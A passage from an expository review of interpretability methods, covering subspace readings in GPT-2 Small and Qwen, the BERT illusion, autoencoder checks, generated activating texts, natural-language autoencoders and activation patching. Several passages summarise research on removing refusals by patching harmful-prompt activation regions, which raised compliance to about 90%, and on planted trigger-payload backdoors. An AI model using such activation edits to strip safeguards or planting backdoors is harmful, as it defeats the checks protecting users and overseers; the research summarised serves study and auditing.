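Huang and Hahn also read two subspaces in layer 11 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, just after the attention sublayer adds its output. They chose subspaces 2 and 6 because patching them had the largest effects on the model's use of remembered facts. The pool combined 2,000 ordinary texts with 250 prompts about pairs of Nobel laureates.

In subspace 2, the contexts depend on how much of a name has appeared so far. After a first name alone, all they have in common is that the token is part of a person's name. Once the name is long enough to identify someone, they share the person's field, such as economics. Subspace 6 seems to hold the field of the last laureate the model recognized, even at unrelated tokens. For example, at the first name "Kenneth", which doesn't yet identify anyone, it still holds "Literature" from the previous laureate.

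Huang and Hahn hypothesize that an MLP retrieves the fact and places it in subspace 2, and that attention heads then pass it to other tokens, where it arrives in a subspace like 6 in a later layer. They think this happens repeatedly across the middle layers, but say that verifying it would take more rigorous experiments. In the main text of their paper, they state more confidently that the two subspaces "indeed encode parametric knowledge", meaning facts the model learned in training.

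The contexts alone support a weaker claim than that. All the statements in the published examples are true, so once a sentence about a laureate is complete, the field is the same whether the model takes it from the text or from memory. "Literature" at "Kenneth" could come from either. Tokens between the first laureate's name and the field would be more informative, because the text has not yet stated the field there. Huang and Hahn also lowered the threshold to 0.7 for subspace 2 and found no clear interpretation for some contexts in subspace 6.

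### The BERT interpretability illusion

Before anyone read subspaces this way, researchers interpreted single neurons by looking at the inputs that activated them most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known warning about this practice in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied BERT, an older transformer that represents text rather than generating it. Its final layer produces a 768-coordinate vector that summarizes each sentence, and they treated each coordinate as a neuron.

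The study used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from the question-answering dataset began with dates and described historical events. Those from the novels described characters taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Each set suggests a clear meaning, but the three meanings are unrelated.

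To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators decide, for each of 87 sets of ten sentences, whether the sentences shared a pattern. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction in the space, and some sentences drawn at random from a corpus. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not whether it was a random draw.

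| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions produced recognizable patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern was no evidence that a neuron was special. Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Going by the bottom row, a single annotator would have found a pattern in about a third of the random sets. Huang and Hahn do not report having several people read the same contexts independently.

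Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The corpora occupy different regions of BERT's space, so the sentences at the far end of a direction come from a different region in each corpus. Nearby sentences also tend to be similar, whichever direction one examines. Finally, people see patterns that may not be there. The average number of patterns that annotators reported per set ranged from 0.56 to 1.6.

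To test the role of closeness, researchers compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar each was to its nearest neighbours. These two groups of similarity scores overlapped more for sets of sentences with a pattern (0.026) than for sets without one (0.010). Both values are low on a scale from 0 to 1, so closeness seems to explain only part of the effect.

The illusion was only partial, because some directions do have a meaning that holds across corpora. Within a single corpus, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily along a neuron for 23% to 30% of the word and neuron pairs tested. It did so in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is far more than chance would produce.

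### From top sentences to nearest neighbours

The finding about closeness applies almost directly here, because recovered contexts are nearest neighbours by construction. Random subspaces would therefore probably have nameable patterns too, so finding such patterns in most of GPT-2 Small's subspaces is weak evidence for the partition. The same token gives four quite different readings in four subspaces, as "a" does in the licence passage, and this is stronger evidence.

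Labels for query activations also depend on the corpus, but less than labels for BERT neurons do. A neuron's label is meant to cover a whole direction, although the top sentences come from one end of it, while a query activation's label covers only the activations near it. If a second corpus contains passages that are just as close but lack the named property, the label was too narrow, as "start year" would have been after layer 9. The new passages still belong to the same preimage, so researchers can widen the label to include them.

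Claims about a whole subspace are more likely to depend on the choice of text, since a subspace that seems to represent topic in web text might seem to represent something else in code or dialogue. Huang and Hahn's pool was fairly varied, but they do not report separate readings for different kinds of text. They could easily do so with the indexes they have already built.

### Evidence from newer models

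Nobody seems to have repeated the BERT experiment on subspaces of a modern language model. The closest evidence comes from the single directions, called features, that sparse autoencoders find. Researchers usually have a language model describe each feature from passages that activate it, then score how well the description identifies other passages that activate the feature.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, and normally trained autoencoders scored 0.90. This control is less strict than BERT's random directions, because the rest of the autoencoder was still trained. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, discusses both results and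 notes that whether the model uses a direction is a separate causal question.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders on trained Pythia language models and on random, untrained versions, in sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. The two often got similar automated interpretability scores, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. When Heap and colleagues replaced the input embeddings with fresh noise at every token, scores fell to about chance, so the features did reflect the text.

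Their results also suggest that reading a subspace as induction output deserves more weight than reading it as the current token. Features of the random models mostly responded to one token or a few, while features of the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. So an untrained transformer, which also carries the token's embedding in its residual stream, might well have a current-token subspace. Induction output is much harder to explain without training. Running NDM on a randomly initialized GPT-2 would show how many of the nine readings after layer 4 depend on training.

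The quality of a description also depends heavily on which passages the describer sees. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compares descriptions written from a feature's strongest activations with those written from a sample of all its activations. A language model then used each description to identify passages that activate the feature. For one feature, it was more accurate with the description from the broad sample (93% against 74%), but for another it was more accurate with the one from the strongest activations (89% against 54%). The two descriptions can differ because, as *Circuit Insights* (2025) explains, the top passages for a feature with one dominant meaning and a few rarer ones almost always show only the dominant one. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that the choice of corpus determines which features one can score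 at all.

### Exemplar partitioning

A more recent method, from Rumbelow's *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), also interprets activations through nearby real examples, but does not divide the stream into subspaces. It goes through a large set of activations one batch at a time. If an activation lies within a set distance of an existing exemplar, it joins the region of the nearest one. Otherwise it becomes the exemplar of a new region. Each exemplar is a real activation with a known prompt, and never changes. Rumbelow avoided running averages because they drifted towards the overall mean and produced huge regions that absorbed most of the data.

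The method subtracts an offset that all activations share, then compares them by cosine distance. Subtracting the offset might also help with subspace 9 in GPT-2 Small. If activations differ mainly in length along one direction, centring makes the short and long ones point in opposite directions, so a cosine search can at least tell them apart.

NDM gives each token a separate value in every subspace, whereas exemplar partitioning assigns it to a single region of the whole stream. Rumbelow acknowledges that this is a limitation. For example, if colour words have a strong colour feature and a weaker one for the language of the sentence, a coarse partition puts French and English words for red in one region. A finer partition separates them, but no region ever stands for "French" alone. A region's label therefore tends to describe whatever dominates the activation, and would probably leave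 out the previous token, for example, if the current token always outweighed it. A correct subspace partition avoids this problem.

The regions also depend on the order of the data, since whichever activation comes first becomes the exemplar. Rumbelow rebuilt the partition of Gemma-2-2B's layer 12 with five different orders and found that one number predicts fairly well which regions return:

$$D=\log_{10}\bigl(n\,c^2\bigr)$$

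Here $n$ is the number of activations in the region, and $c$ is 1 if they all point the same way and gets smaller as they spread out. Regions in the top fifth by $D$ had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 with their counterparts in other runs, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the bottom fifth. A researcher can therefore set aside the least stable regions before reading any of them. Huang and Hahn report no comparable measure for their subspaces.

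On AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts, Rumbelow used labelled texts to choose the best region for each concept and then tested that region on new texts. The average of a region's activations scored 0.937, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the same resolution, the exemplar alone scored 0.832, which suggests that a single activation can represent its neighbourhood poorly. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.931, so vocabulary is nearly enough to recognize most of these concepts.

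Unlike the readings of GPT-2 Small, another test had a known answer. It used 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Rumbelow looked for regions that contained activations from the fine-tuned model but none from the original, and listed the vocabulary tokens closest to each region's average. In 17 models, the secret word was among the top four tokens for at least one region. In two more, the top tokens were related to it, such as "novels" for "book". This is good evidence that regions can reveal information not stated in the text. However, the labels came from the model's vocabulary, not from reading contexts, and Rumbelow knew the secret words when judging which tokens were related.

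The same paper gives an example of a region that one can read correctly without learning what the model will do. In the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, at the layers that best separated harmful from benign prompts, almost all harmful prompts fell into regions that contained no benign ones. Those regions also contained 75 of the 78 harmful prompts that Llama went on to answer. Rumbelow then replaced the harmful regions' component of the activations with the average from benign regions. At layer 14, this raised the share of harmful prompts that the models answered from zero to 88% in Gemma and 91% in Llama. At the layers with the best separation, it raised the share to only 22% and 16%.

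## Testing an interpretation on contexts it was not drawn from

When someone describes what ten passages share, the description will nearly always fit those ten. Without intervening in the model, researchers can test whether it also fits the rest of the preimage. They need passages the writer has not seen and a way to score predictions based on the description.

### The held-out test

For a query activation in one of GPT-2 Small's subspaces, the test could run as follows.

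1. Split the stored texts in two, and retrieve the recovered contexts from one half only.
2. Read them, write the description, and freeze it together with the distance measure and the threshold.
3. Give a judge (a person or a language model) the description and a sample of passages from the other half. The judge predicts which ones belong to the preimage, without seeing any distances.
4. Run the passages through the model, check which ones do belong, and score the predictions.

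Adjusting the threshold case by case, as Huang and Hahn did, is reasonable while exploring, but in a test it would let researchers pick whichever threshold made the description look best. Researchers should also remove held-out passages that are near-copies of those used to write the description. Software licences are an extreme case, because the same paragraphs recur word for word in many files, so the writer may in effect have already read a "held-out" passage.

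Suppose there are 1,000 held-out passages, of which 20 belong to the preimage. The judge accepts 40, and 16 of those are right:

| | Belongs to the preimage | Does not belong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 16 | 24 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 956 |

Recall, the share of the preimage that the judge found, is 16/20, or 80%. Precision, the share of accepted passages that belong to the preimage, is 16/40, or 40%. Accuracy is 972/1,000, or 97.2%, but a judge who accepted nothing would score 98%. Accuracy is therefore close to useless when few passages belong, as will nearly always be the case here.

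Low recall means the description is too narrow. Low precision usually means the activation encodes something the description leaves out, as with the Greater-than prompts for the year 79.

Precision also depends on how many members of the preimage the researchers put in the sample. If $r$ is recall, $f$ is the share of non-members that the judge wrongly accepts, and $\pi$ is the share of members in the sample, then

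$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 24/980, or about 0.024. The same description and the same judge then give very different results:

| Share of passages that belong | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% |
| 1 in 50 | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |

A sample with equal numbers of members and non-members saves effort, but precision on it is a poor guide to precision on ordinary text. It would be better to report $r$ and $f$ separately, along with how common members are in the corpus. Recall estimates are also imprecise when the sample has few members. With 20 members, a measured recall of 80% is compatible with a true recall of about 58% to 92%.

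Testing a claim about a whole subspace requires new query activations as well as new passages. The description is then a rule, such as "neighbours share the previous token", which gives a different prediction for each query. A short program could score the rules for current token, previous token and position without a judge. Huang and Hahn report no such score, though their indexes contain most of what is needed to compute one.

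### Detection and fuzzing

The automated interpretability scores for sparse autoencoders are a version of this test. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses two common variants. In both, the describer is given the activating tokens marked. For the detection score, a second language model judges which held-out passages activate the direction. For the fuzzing score, it is given passages with some tokens marked and judges where the marks are correct.

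Detection and fuzzing scores can differ in a case like the previous-token subspace. One description might be that the current token is "under", and another that the previous token is "under". Detection would rate them about equally, because a word nearly always follows "under", so almost any passage that fits one description also fits the other. Fuzzing would separate them, because the marked token should be "under" for the first description and the next word for the second. Fuzzing would add less for the topic subspace, because many tokens in a passage about licences could be marked.

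Neither score shows that the description names the right property. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) recall a warning from OpenAI's early work on describing neurons that a predictive test can't distinguish a label for what a direction does from a label for a correlate. A label for a correlate may score well and then fail when the data change.

### What to compare the score with

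To interpret a recall of 80%, we need to know what a bad description would have scored. The easiest comparison is to shuffle the descriptions, so the judge applies the description of one query activation to the preimage of another. In the example, if an unrelated description led the judge to accept 40 passages, an average of about 0.8 passages would be correct, compared with 16 for the real description. Shuffling also helps identify descriptions such as "formal written English", which would do nearly as well on any other query.

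To test whether the subspace is special, we have to repeat the whole procedure, from retrieval to scoring, on random subspaces of the same sizes. Shuffling the descriptions doesn't test this. Given the BERT result, descriptions of random subspaces might well predict held-out passages too. Only the margin between the two scores would then be evidence for NDM's partition, though high scores for both would still be informative about the individual activations.

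The third comparison uses a different kind of text. If the description is based on web pages, the held-out passages should include some source code, dialogue or fiction. This is the most direct way to detect the correlates that Šekrst and Geld mention, because properties that occur together in one corpus often occur separately in another.

### Counterexamples and minimal pairs

Random held-out passages seldom include the cases that would decide between two descriptions, so writing those cases is often quicker. A counterexample is an input that lacks the named property but is otherwise as similar as possible to the recovered contexts. If it is in the preimage, the description is wrong or too narrow. Huang and colleagues tried such inputs for their own interpretations, and the inputs always fell outside the preimage.

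Huang and colleagues' addition model is a good example. To add two numbers, a model needs only the sum of the two digits in each place, so an activation might encode either the sum or the digits themselves. For one activation, where the digits were 2 and 5, other pairs that add up to 7 gave distant activations, so it encoded the digits separately. For another, where the tens digits added up to 9, the pairs 7 and 2, 6 and 3, and 1 and 8 all fell in the preimage, so it encoded only the sum. They found activations that encoded only the sum just when the tens digits added up to 9. This is the only case in which a carry from the ones place can continue to the hundreds, and they suspect that the model treats it specially.

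A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one respect. If the previous-token reading is right, changing "under" to "over" in "under a different licence" should move the activation at "a" out of the preimage. The activation should stay in the preimage if we keep "under" and change the topic, the position and the words further back. We need this second test because the first shows only that "under" matters, not that the other properties don't.

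These tests take little compute, since each needs a single run of the model. Their weakness is that someone has to think of the right alternative. People who write counterexamples to their own description will probably miss whatever they overlooked when writing it.

### Checking a decoder that generates contexts

Another way to get new passages is to generate them, but a generator's output needs checking in two respects.

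Correctness is easy to check, because the researcher can run every generated text through the original model, as Huang and colleagues did. A text that falls outside the threshold then does no harm.

Completeness is harder to check. If the decoder never generated some group of inputs that belong to the preimage, the inputs it did generate would have more in common than the full preimage does, and the reader would overestimate what the activation encodes. Huang and colleagues checked for this on the addition task, where they could list every input. They plotted each input's distance from several query activations against the probability that the decoder would generate it. A systematic gap would appear as inputs that were close to the query but very unlikely to be generated, and they found none. Inputs near the edge of the preimage sometimes had a low probability under the decoder's default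 settings, but sampling more randomly and adding noise to the query activation made the probabilities more even.

Nobody can list all English passages, so a complete check of this kind is impossible for ordinary text. Huang and colleagues recommend using counterexamples instead. A partial check would be to take passages that a corpus search has placed in the preimage and calculate how likely the decoder was to generate them. This would reveal groups of passages that the decoder misses, if the corpus contains them.

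### InverseScope

Huang and colleagues mostly judged their samples by eye. Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, turned the last step into a number. A researcher first has to write the hypothesis as a function $f$ that assigns a label to every input. For IOI prompts, $f$ might return the name that occurs only once. The feature consistency rate is then

$$\text{FCR}(f)=\mathbb E_{\hat x}\;\mathbb E_{x\sim P(x;\hat z)}\bigl[\mathbf 1\{f(x)=f(\hat x)\}\bigr],\qquad P(x;\hat z)\propto k\bigl(d(z(x),\hat z)/\epsilon\bigr)$$

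Here $\hat x$ is an input, $\hat z$ is its activation, and $P$ is a distribution over other inputs that gives more weight to those with nearby activations. The function $k$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance $d$, and $\epsilon$ sets the scale. In words, one picks an input, generates neighbours for it, and counts how often they have the same label.

Of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, the five with the highest rates for the indirect object were all heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified as copying or suppressing that name. This is good evidence that the measure works on heads whose function is known. Luo and colleagues also improved the generator. On average, 3.5% of its samples fell outside the preimage, compared with 10.2% for InversionView's decoder. For the worst head, the rate fell from 60.5% to 31.7%.

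If $k$ is a plain cut-off, then $P$ covers the preimage evenly and the feature consistency rate is the description's recall. The rate doesn't measure precision, so a label that is the same for every IOI prompt, such as "contains two names", would score 100% at every head. The rate is informative for the indirect object because there are many possible names, so agreement by chance is rare. For a coarse property such as topic, one would also have to check how often inputs with the same label fall outside the preimage.

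The generator worked reliably only on inputs of a few tens of tokens, and Luo and colleagues trained it separately on prompts for each task. A July 2026 revision of *InverseScope* extends the method to models with up to 14 billion parameters and to inputs unlike those in its training data.

### Rewarding text that activates a direction

De Schamphelaere and colleagues train a model specifically to write texts whose activations are similar to a given direction, whereas the decoders described so far learn to recover the text that an activation came from and produce texts with similar activations as a by-product. Their maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM) is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B. It receives a direction in the residual stream after layer 42 and writes a short text. They first train it with supervised learning on pairs of directions and texts, then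 with reinforcement learning. The reward is the highest cosine similarity between the direction and the original model's activation at any of the last 16 tokens of the generated text.

After subtracting the average activation, a single generated text reached an average cosine of 0.80 on activations from held-out passages, and the best of 64 reached 0.87. The best match in a corpus of 10 million tokens reached 0.60. Each doubling of the corpus added about 0.025 in a similar comparison, so a search would need very roughly 2.5 billion tokens to do as well as one generated text. Huang and Hahn searched about 1.2 million activations per layer in GPT-2 Small. The gap may be narrower there, because the model is much smaller and a subspace is easier to match than a whole stream. Still, the comparison suggests that some of their queries had few neighbours because the pool was small.

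#### Steering vectors

The most useful experiments are those in which researchers know what a direction should mean. A steering vector is a direction that one adds to the residual stream to push the output towards some concept. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built 334 of them, each from 48 texts that express a concept and 48 that do not. A language model then looked at eight texts for each vector and chose the concept from ten candidates:

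| Source of the eight texts | Correct concept |
|---|---|
| Held-out texts labelled with the concept | 99.4% |
| MAEM | 95.8% |
| Corpus search, 10 million tokens | 61.4% |
| Model before MAEM training | 19.5% |
| MAEM texts for a different vector | 0% |

The shuffled control in the bottom row rules out the possibility that the judge can guess the concept from the list of candidates. The corpus row is more worrying for anyone who reads recovered contexts, because the passages that matched a vector best were often about something else, and a reader would have had no way of knowing. On a second set of 119 vectors, which represent behaviours such as those of a persona, MAEM scored 83.7% and corpus search scored 51.3%.

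Choosing among ten candidates is easier than writing a description from scratch. A steering vector may also be harder to search with than an actual activation, because there may be no passage that produces anything like it. The 61.4% is therefore probably not a good estimate of how often readings of recovered contexts are wrong.

#### Planted backdoors

In another test, De Schamphelaere and colleagues set the correct answer in advance by training 48 small add-ons to the model's weights. Each add-on makes the model produce a few set words (the payload) after a trigger. For example, a mention of Norway might lead to "rage, hate, destroy". Each add-on reads a single direction and writes a single direction, so the direction it reads should match the trigger and the direction it writes should match the payload.

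When the trigger was a theme such as Norway, dogs or the violin, 85% of MAEM's texts for the direction the add-on writes contained a payload word. When the trigger was a three-digit code, 21% did. Corpus search rarely found the payload. For the direction the add-on reads, 69% of MAEM's texts named the theme, compared with 49% for corpus search. None of MAEM's texts named a numeric code, compared with 5% for corpus search. Less than 2% of texts matched when scored against the wrong add-on's trigger or payload.

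The 69% is somewhat generous because the researchers counted whichever of the direction's two signs named the trigger more often, which requires already knowing the trigger. Counting both signs gives 35%. The payload result is still stronger than most evidence of this kind. The add-on writes that direction, so its function is known by construction, and the texts correctly showed which words it would lead to. The failure on numeric codes shows that MAEM's texts can also miss information that is present. The add-ons fired on over 95% of prompts with the right code, but reading more of the texts would not have revealed that code.

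#### Narrow descriptions

Generated texts are worse than corpus passages for writing descriptions. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe sparse-autoencoder features from either MAEM's generated texts or corpus passages, then ran the detection test on held-out corpus passages. Descriptions from MAEM's texts matched 38% of the passages that activate the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions from corpus passages. In the earlier example with 20 members, that would mean finding about 8 instead of about 14. However, the descriptions from MAEM's texts also matched fewer passages that do not activate the feature, so they were accurate but too specific.

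De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the gap to the reward, which favours the single best match and ignores variety. By their measure of diversity, eight MAEM texts amount to about 2.2 distinct texts, and eight corpus passages to about 2.9. Picking the most varied MAEM texts did not close the gap, so lack of variety may not be the only cause. Another could be that the test passages came from a corpus, which favours descriptions written from corpus passages.

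For 6.5% of the features, none of 64 generated texts activated the feature. With eight texts, the failure rate was 29% for features related to lists and tables and 0.1% for features about topics. If this pattern carries over to subspaces, generated contexts would be least reliable for a position subspace, where a plain search works well.

All of these results are for single directions. One could turn a query activation from a subspace into a direction $v$ by setting all the other blocks to zero and rotating back, but MAEM's reward would then measure something slightly different from closeness in the subspace:

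$$\cos(v,h)=\cos\bigl(\hat h^{(s)}_q,\ \hat h^{(s)}\bigr)\cdot\frac{\lVert \hat h^{(s)}\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

The first factor is the similarity Huang and Hahn use between the query's block $\hat h^{(s)}_q$ and the same block for the new text. The second is the block's share of the stream's length. If that share is a fifth, a perfect match scores only 0.2, and the generator can raise its reward by making the block longer instead of improving the match. A version for subspaces would have to reward only the first factor.

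### Natural-language autoencoders

A different approach is to skip the passages and train a language model to describe the activation directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this at Anthropic for several Claude models. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for a small error, which the researchers report as the fraction of variance explained:

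$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\tilde h\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\tilde h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The Claude NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that an NLA did about as well as MAEM on the steering vectors described above, getting 92.8% of concepts correct.

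The descriptions also contain false statements. According to one description, a text on Korean historical records mentioned a particular royal chronicle, but it did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually fit the general subject, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The team therefore reads the descriptions for themes, gives less weight to details, and confirms important findings by other means, such as interventions.

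There is only weak evidence that the reconstruction score penalizes false claims. Removing a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but only on average. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested claims one at a time on a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. It used minimal pairs, changing a single claim in a description to a false alternative and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims tested made a noticeable difference, although the descriptions as a whole reconstructed the activations well. Rewording the descriptions did little harm, but masking their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend on the gist of a description.

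The 2% is a lower bound, because a similar check detected a topic only 28% of the time in a control where the activation was known to encode it. Dingeto also found that specific facts were much harder than gist to recover from these activations with a probe, so many of the details were probably missing from the activation. If so, the verbalizer was making them up, and the score didn't discourage this.

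Dingeto then built small artificial tasks in which the content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the two parts developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor still relied on. A second reconstructor, trained without seeing the pair's descriptions, made little use of this wording but still relied on the true claims. In one task, a probe could recover facts 55% to 72% of the time, but the descriptions stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. The absence of a property from an NLA's description is therefore poor evidence that the activation lacks it.

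Šekrst and Geld make the general objection that a good reconstruction shows that the text is sufficient to identify the activation, not that the text describes it correctly. A library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its plot. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLA descriptions were a poor way to distinguish true accounts from false ones. It conjectures that reconstruction doesn't reward truth, because a reconstructor that responds smoothly to changes in the text gives nearly the same vector whether an altered claim is true or false.

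More training may not help. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims NLAs make and let them use several layers and tokens at once. Results on all their tests improved early in training, but with further training they got worse on some tests of whether an NLA reveals hidden information.

### The describer's own knowledge

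Any language model that describes activations also has its own knowledge of the world. If it describes an activation as being about Japan's currency, the yen, it may have decoded "yen" from the activation, or it may have decoded only "Japan" and filled in the rest from that knowledge. In the second case, the description doesn't show whether the studied model had retrieved "yen".

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on two methods older than NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt for a copy of the model with no extra training, while latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. On Llama-3.1-8B, LIT answered 64% correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The same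 base model also answered 64% correctly when given only the original text. A good score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a method reads anything beyond the input.

Li and colleagues then taught the studied model facts that no describer could already know, such as the favourite foods and sports of invented people. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes, although the model had learned the facts. Next they taught the describer the same kind of facts. LIT's average accuracy rose to 24% when the studied model also knew the facts, but it was 27% when the studied model had never seen them and a faithful describer should have had nothing to report. LIT therefore did no better when the activations could contain the answer. Some of its accuracy is guesswork, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers.

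It is less clear how far this applies to NLAs, which train on activations rather than on questions with known answers. In one of their best results, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained on fabricated documents about an Oxford study of flaws in reward models. The NLA sometimes named that study, even though its own training text never mentioned it. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so it already had the study in its weights, and the description doesn't show whether the name came from there or from the activation. That matters to someone who wants to know what the activation encodes, but not to an auditor who only wants to know whether the model has learned about the study.

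In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) separate the two sources more cleanly. One model turns the activation back into text without seeing any question. A second model answers questions from that text alone, so a reader can see what information it was given. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best version correctly answered 62.5% of questions about the gist and 62.3% of questions about details, compared with 45.4% and 53.1% for the strongest earlier method. Heavy training had a drawback, as more than a third of its outputs were highly repetitive.

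The first model's text can still include plausible details that the activation doesn't encode, and Zhao and colleagues score that text against the original passage, which isn't quite the right target. If an activation encodes only that an awards ceremony took place, a text with the wrong host may be in the preimage too. Because the output is an ordinary passage, one can check this as Huang and colleagues did with their decoder, by running the passage through the studied model and measuring the distance between its activation and the original one. A description such as "this activation is about an awards ceremony" has no corresponding activation to compare, so it needs the held-out test like any other interpretation.

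## Patching a subspace with its value on a counterfactual input

A description can predict held-out contexts perfectly and still name something the model never uses. To check whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the subspace activation during a run and see whether the output changes. Huang and Hahn did this for every subspace NDM found after four layers of GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had traced circuits. They also tested one layer each of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, where they had no detailed circuits for comparison.

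### Replacing one block

A subspace patch involves three runs of the model. The clean run uses the ordinary input, and the corrupted run uses the counterfactual input. The patched run uses the ordinary input again, but replaces one block, at a chosen layer and token, with its value from the corrupted run. We then compare the patched run's output with the clean run's.

Let $h_{\text{cln}}$ and $h_{\text{crp}}$ be the residual-stream vectors from the clean and corrupted runs at that layer and token. The first step is to rotate both:

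$$\hat h_{\text{cln}}=R\,h_{\text{cln}},\qquad \hat h_{\text{crp}}=R\,h_{\text{crp}}$$

Then one takes block $s$ from the corrupted vector and all other blocks from the clean one, and rotates the result back:

$$\bar h=R^\top\begin{bmatrix}\hat h^{(1)}_{\text{cln}}\\ \vdots\\ \hat h^{(s)}_{\text{crp}}\\ \vdots\\ \hat h^{(S)}_{\text{cln}}\end{bmatrix}=h_{\text{cln}}+R_s^\top\bigl(\hat h^{(s)}_{\text{crp}}-\hat h^{(s)}_{\text{cln}}\bigr)$$

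Here $R_s$ is the set of rows of $R$ that produce block $s$. The model then finishes the run from $\bar h$.

The right-hand side shows that a patch adds only the difference between the two inputs within that block. A patch therefore changes nothing if the block has the same value on both inputs, and it doesn't affect the output if later layers don't use the difference. A clear effect is evidence that the block depends on the changed property and that later layers use it, but this evidence can be misleading if the model would never produce the patched vector by itself.

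*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats patching neurons, attention heads and whole layers as special cases of subspace patching. If the state is split into subspaces, patching all of them at once replaces the whole state. The effects of patching each subspace separately need not add up to the effect of patching them all, because later layers are nonlinear.

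Another option is to keep one subspace and replace everything else. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) learns a subspace for a task, sets the rest of the residual stream to its average over unrelated text, and measures how much performance remains on held-out examples. This tests whether the subspace is enough for the task. Huang and Hahn's patches test the weaker claim that changing one block is enough to change the answer.

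### Choosing the layer

The patch has to come after the information has reached the token and before later components have read it. In the IOI circuit, for example, heads up to layer 4 copy each name to the token that follows it. If we patched that information after layer 3, head 11 of layer 4 would write the original name back in, and patching even the right subspace would have almost no effect. If we patched it after layer 5, the heads in layer 5 would already have read the original, so only one later head would respond to the change. Huang and Hahn therefore patch after layer 4.

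Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show that the effect of a patch depends heavily on the layer. They gave Pythia models a copying task and replaced the whole residual-stream vector at the last token with the vector from another prompt. At layers 0 to 2, the output never followed the other prompt. At the best layer, which was always in the later part of the model, the output followed the other prompt 92% to 98% of the time in the four larger models. Someone who patched only the early layers might have concluded that this vector plays no part in copying.

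A layer that appears to lie between the heads that write the target information and those that read it may not do so if the known circuit is incomplete. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) ran the IOI circuit with average activations in place of everything outside it. The circuit agreed with GPT-2 Small on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those where the model prefers the repeated name. On fresh prompts, restoring selected heads at particular tokens raised agreement on such errors from 14% to 75%. Some heads outside the circuit therefore matter, and they may read or write the target information at other layers. But errors made up less than 1% of the fresh prompts, so this gap would hardly change an average over many prompts.

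### The five tests on GPT-2 Small

Each test changes one piece of information that the circuit is known to use:

| Target information | Patch after | Patched token | Counterfactual input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | layer 4 | the token after each name in the first clause | position swap |
| Position of the repeated name | layer 6 | second mention of the repeated name | position swap |
| Position of the repeated name | layer 8 | last token | position swap |
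| The repeated name itself | layer 8 | last token | name swap |
| Start year | layer 9 | last token | last two digits of the year become 01 |

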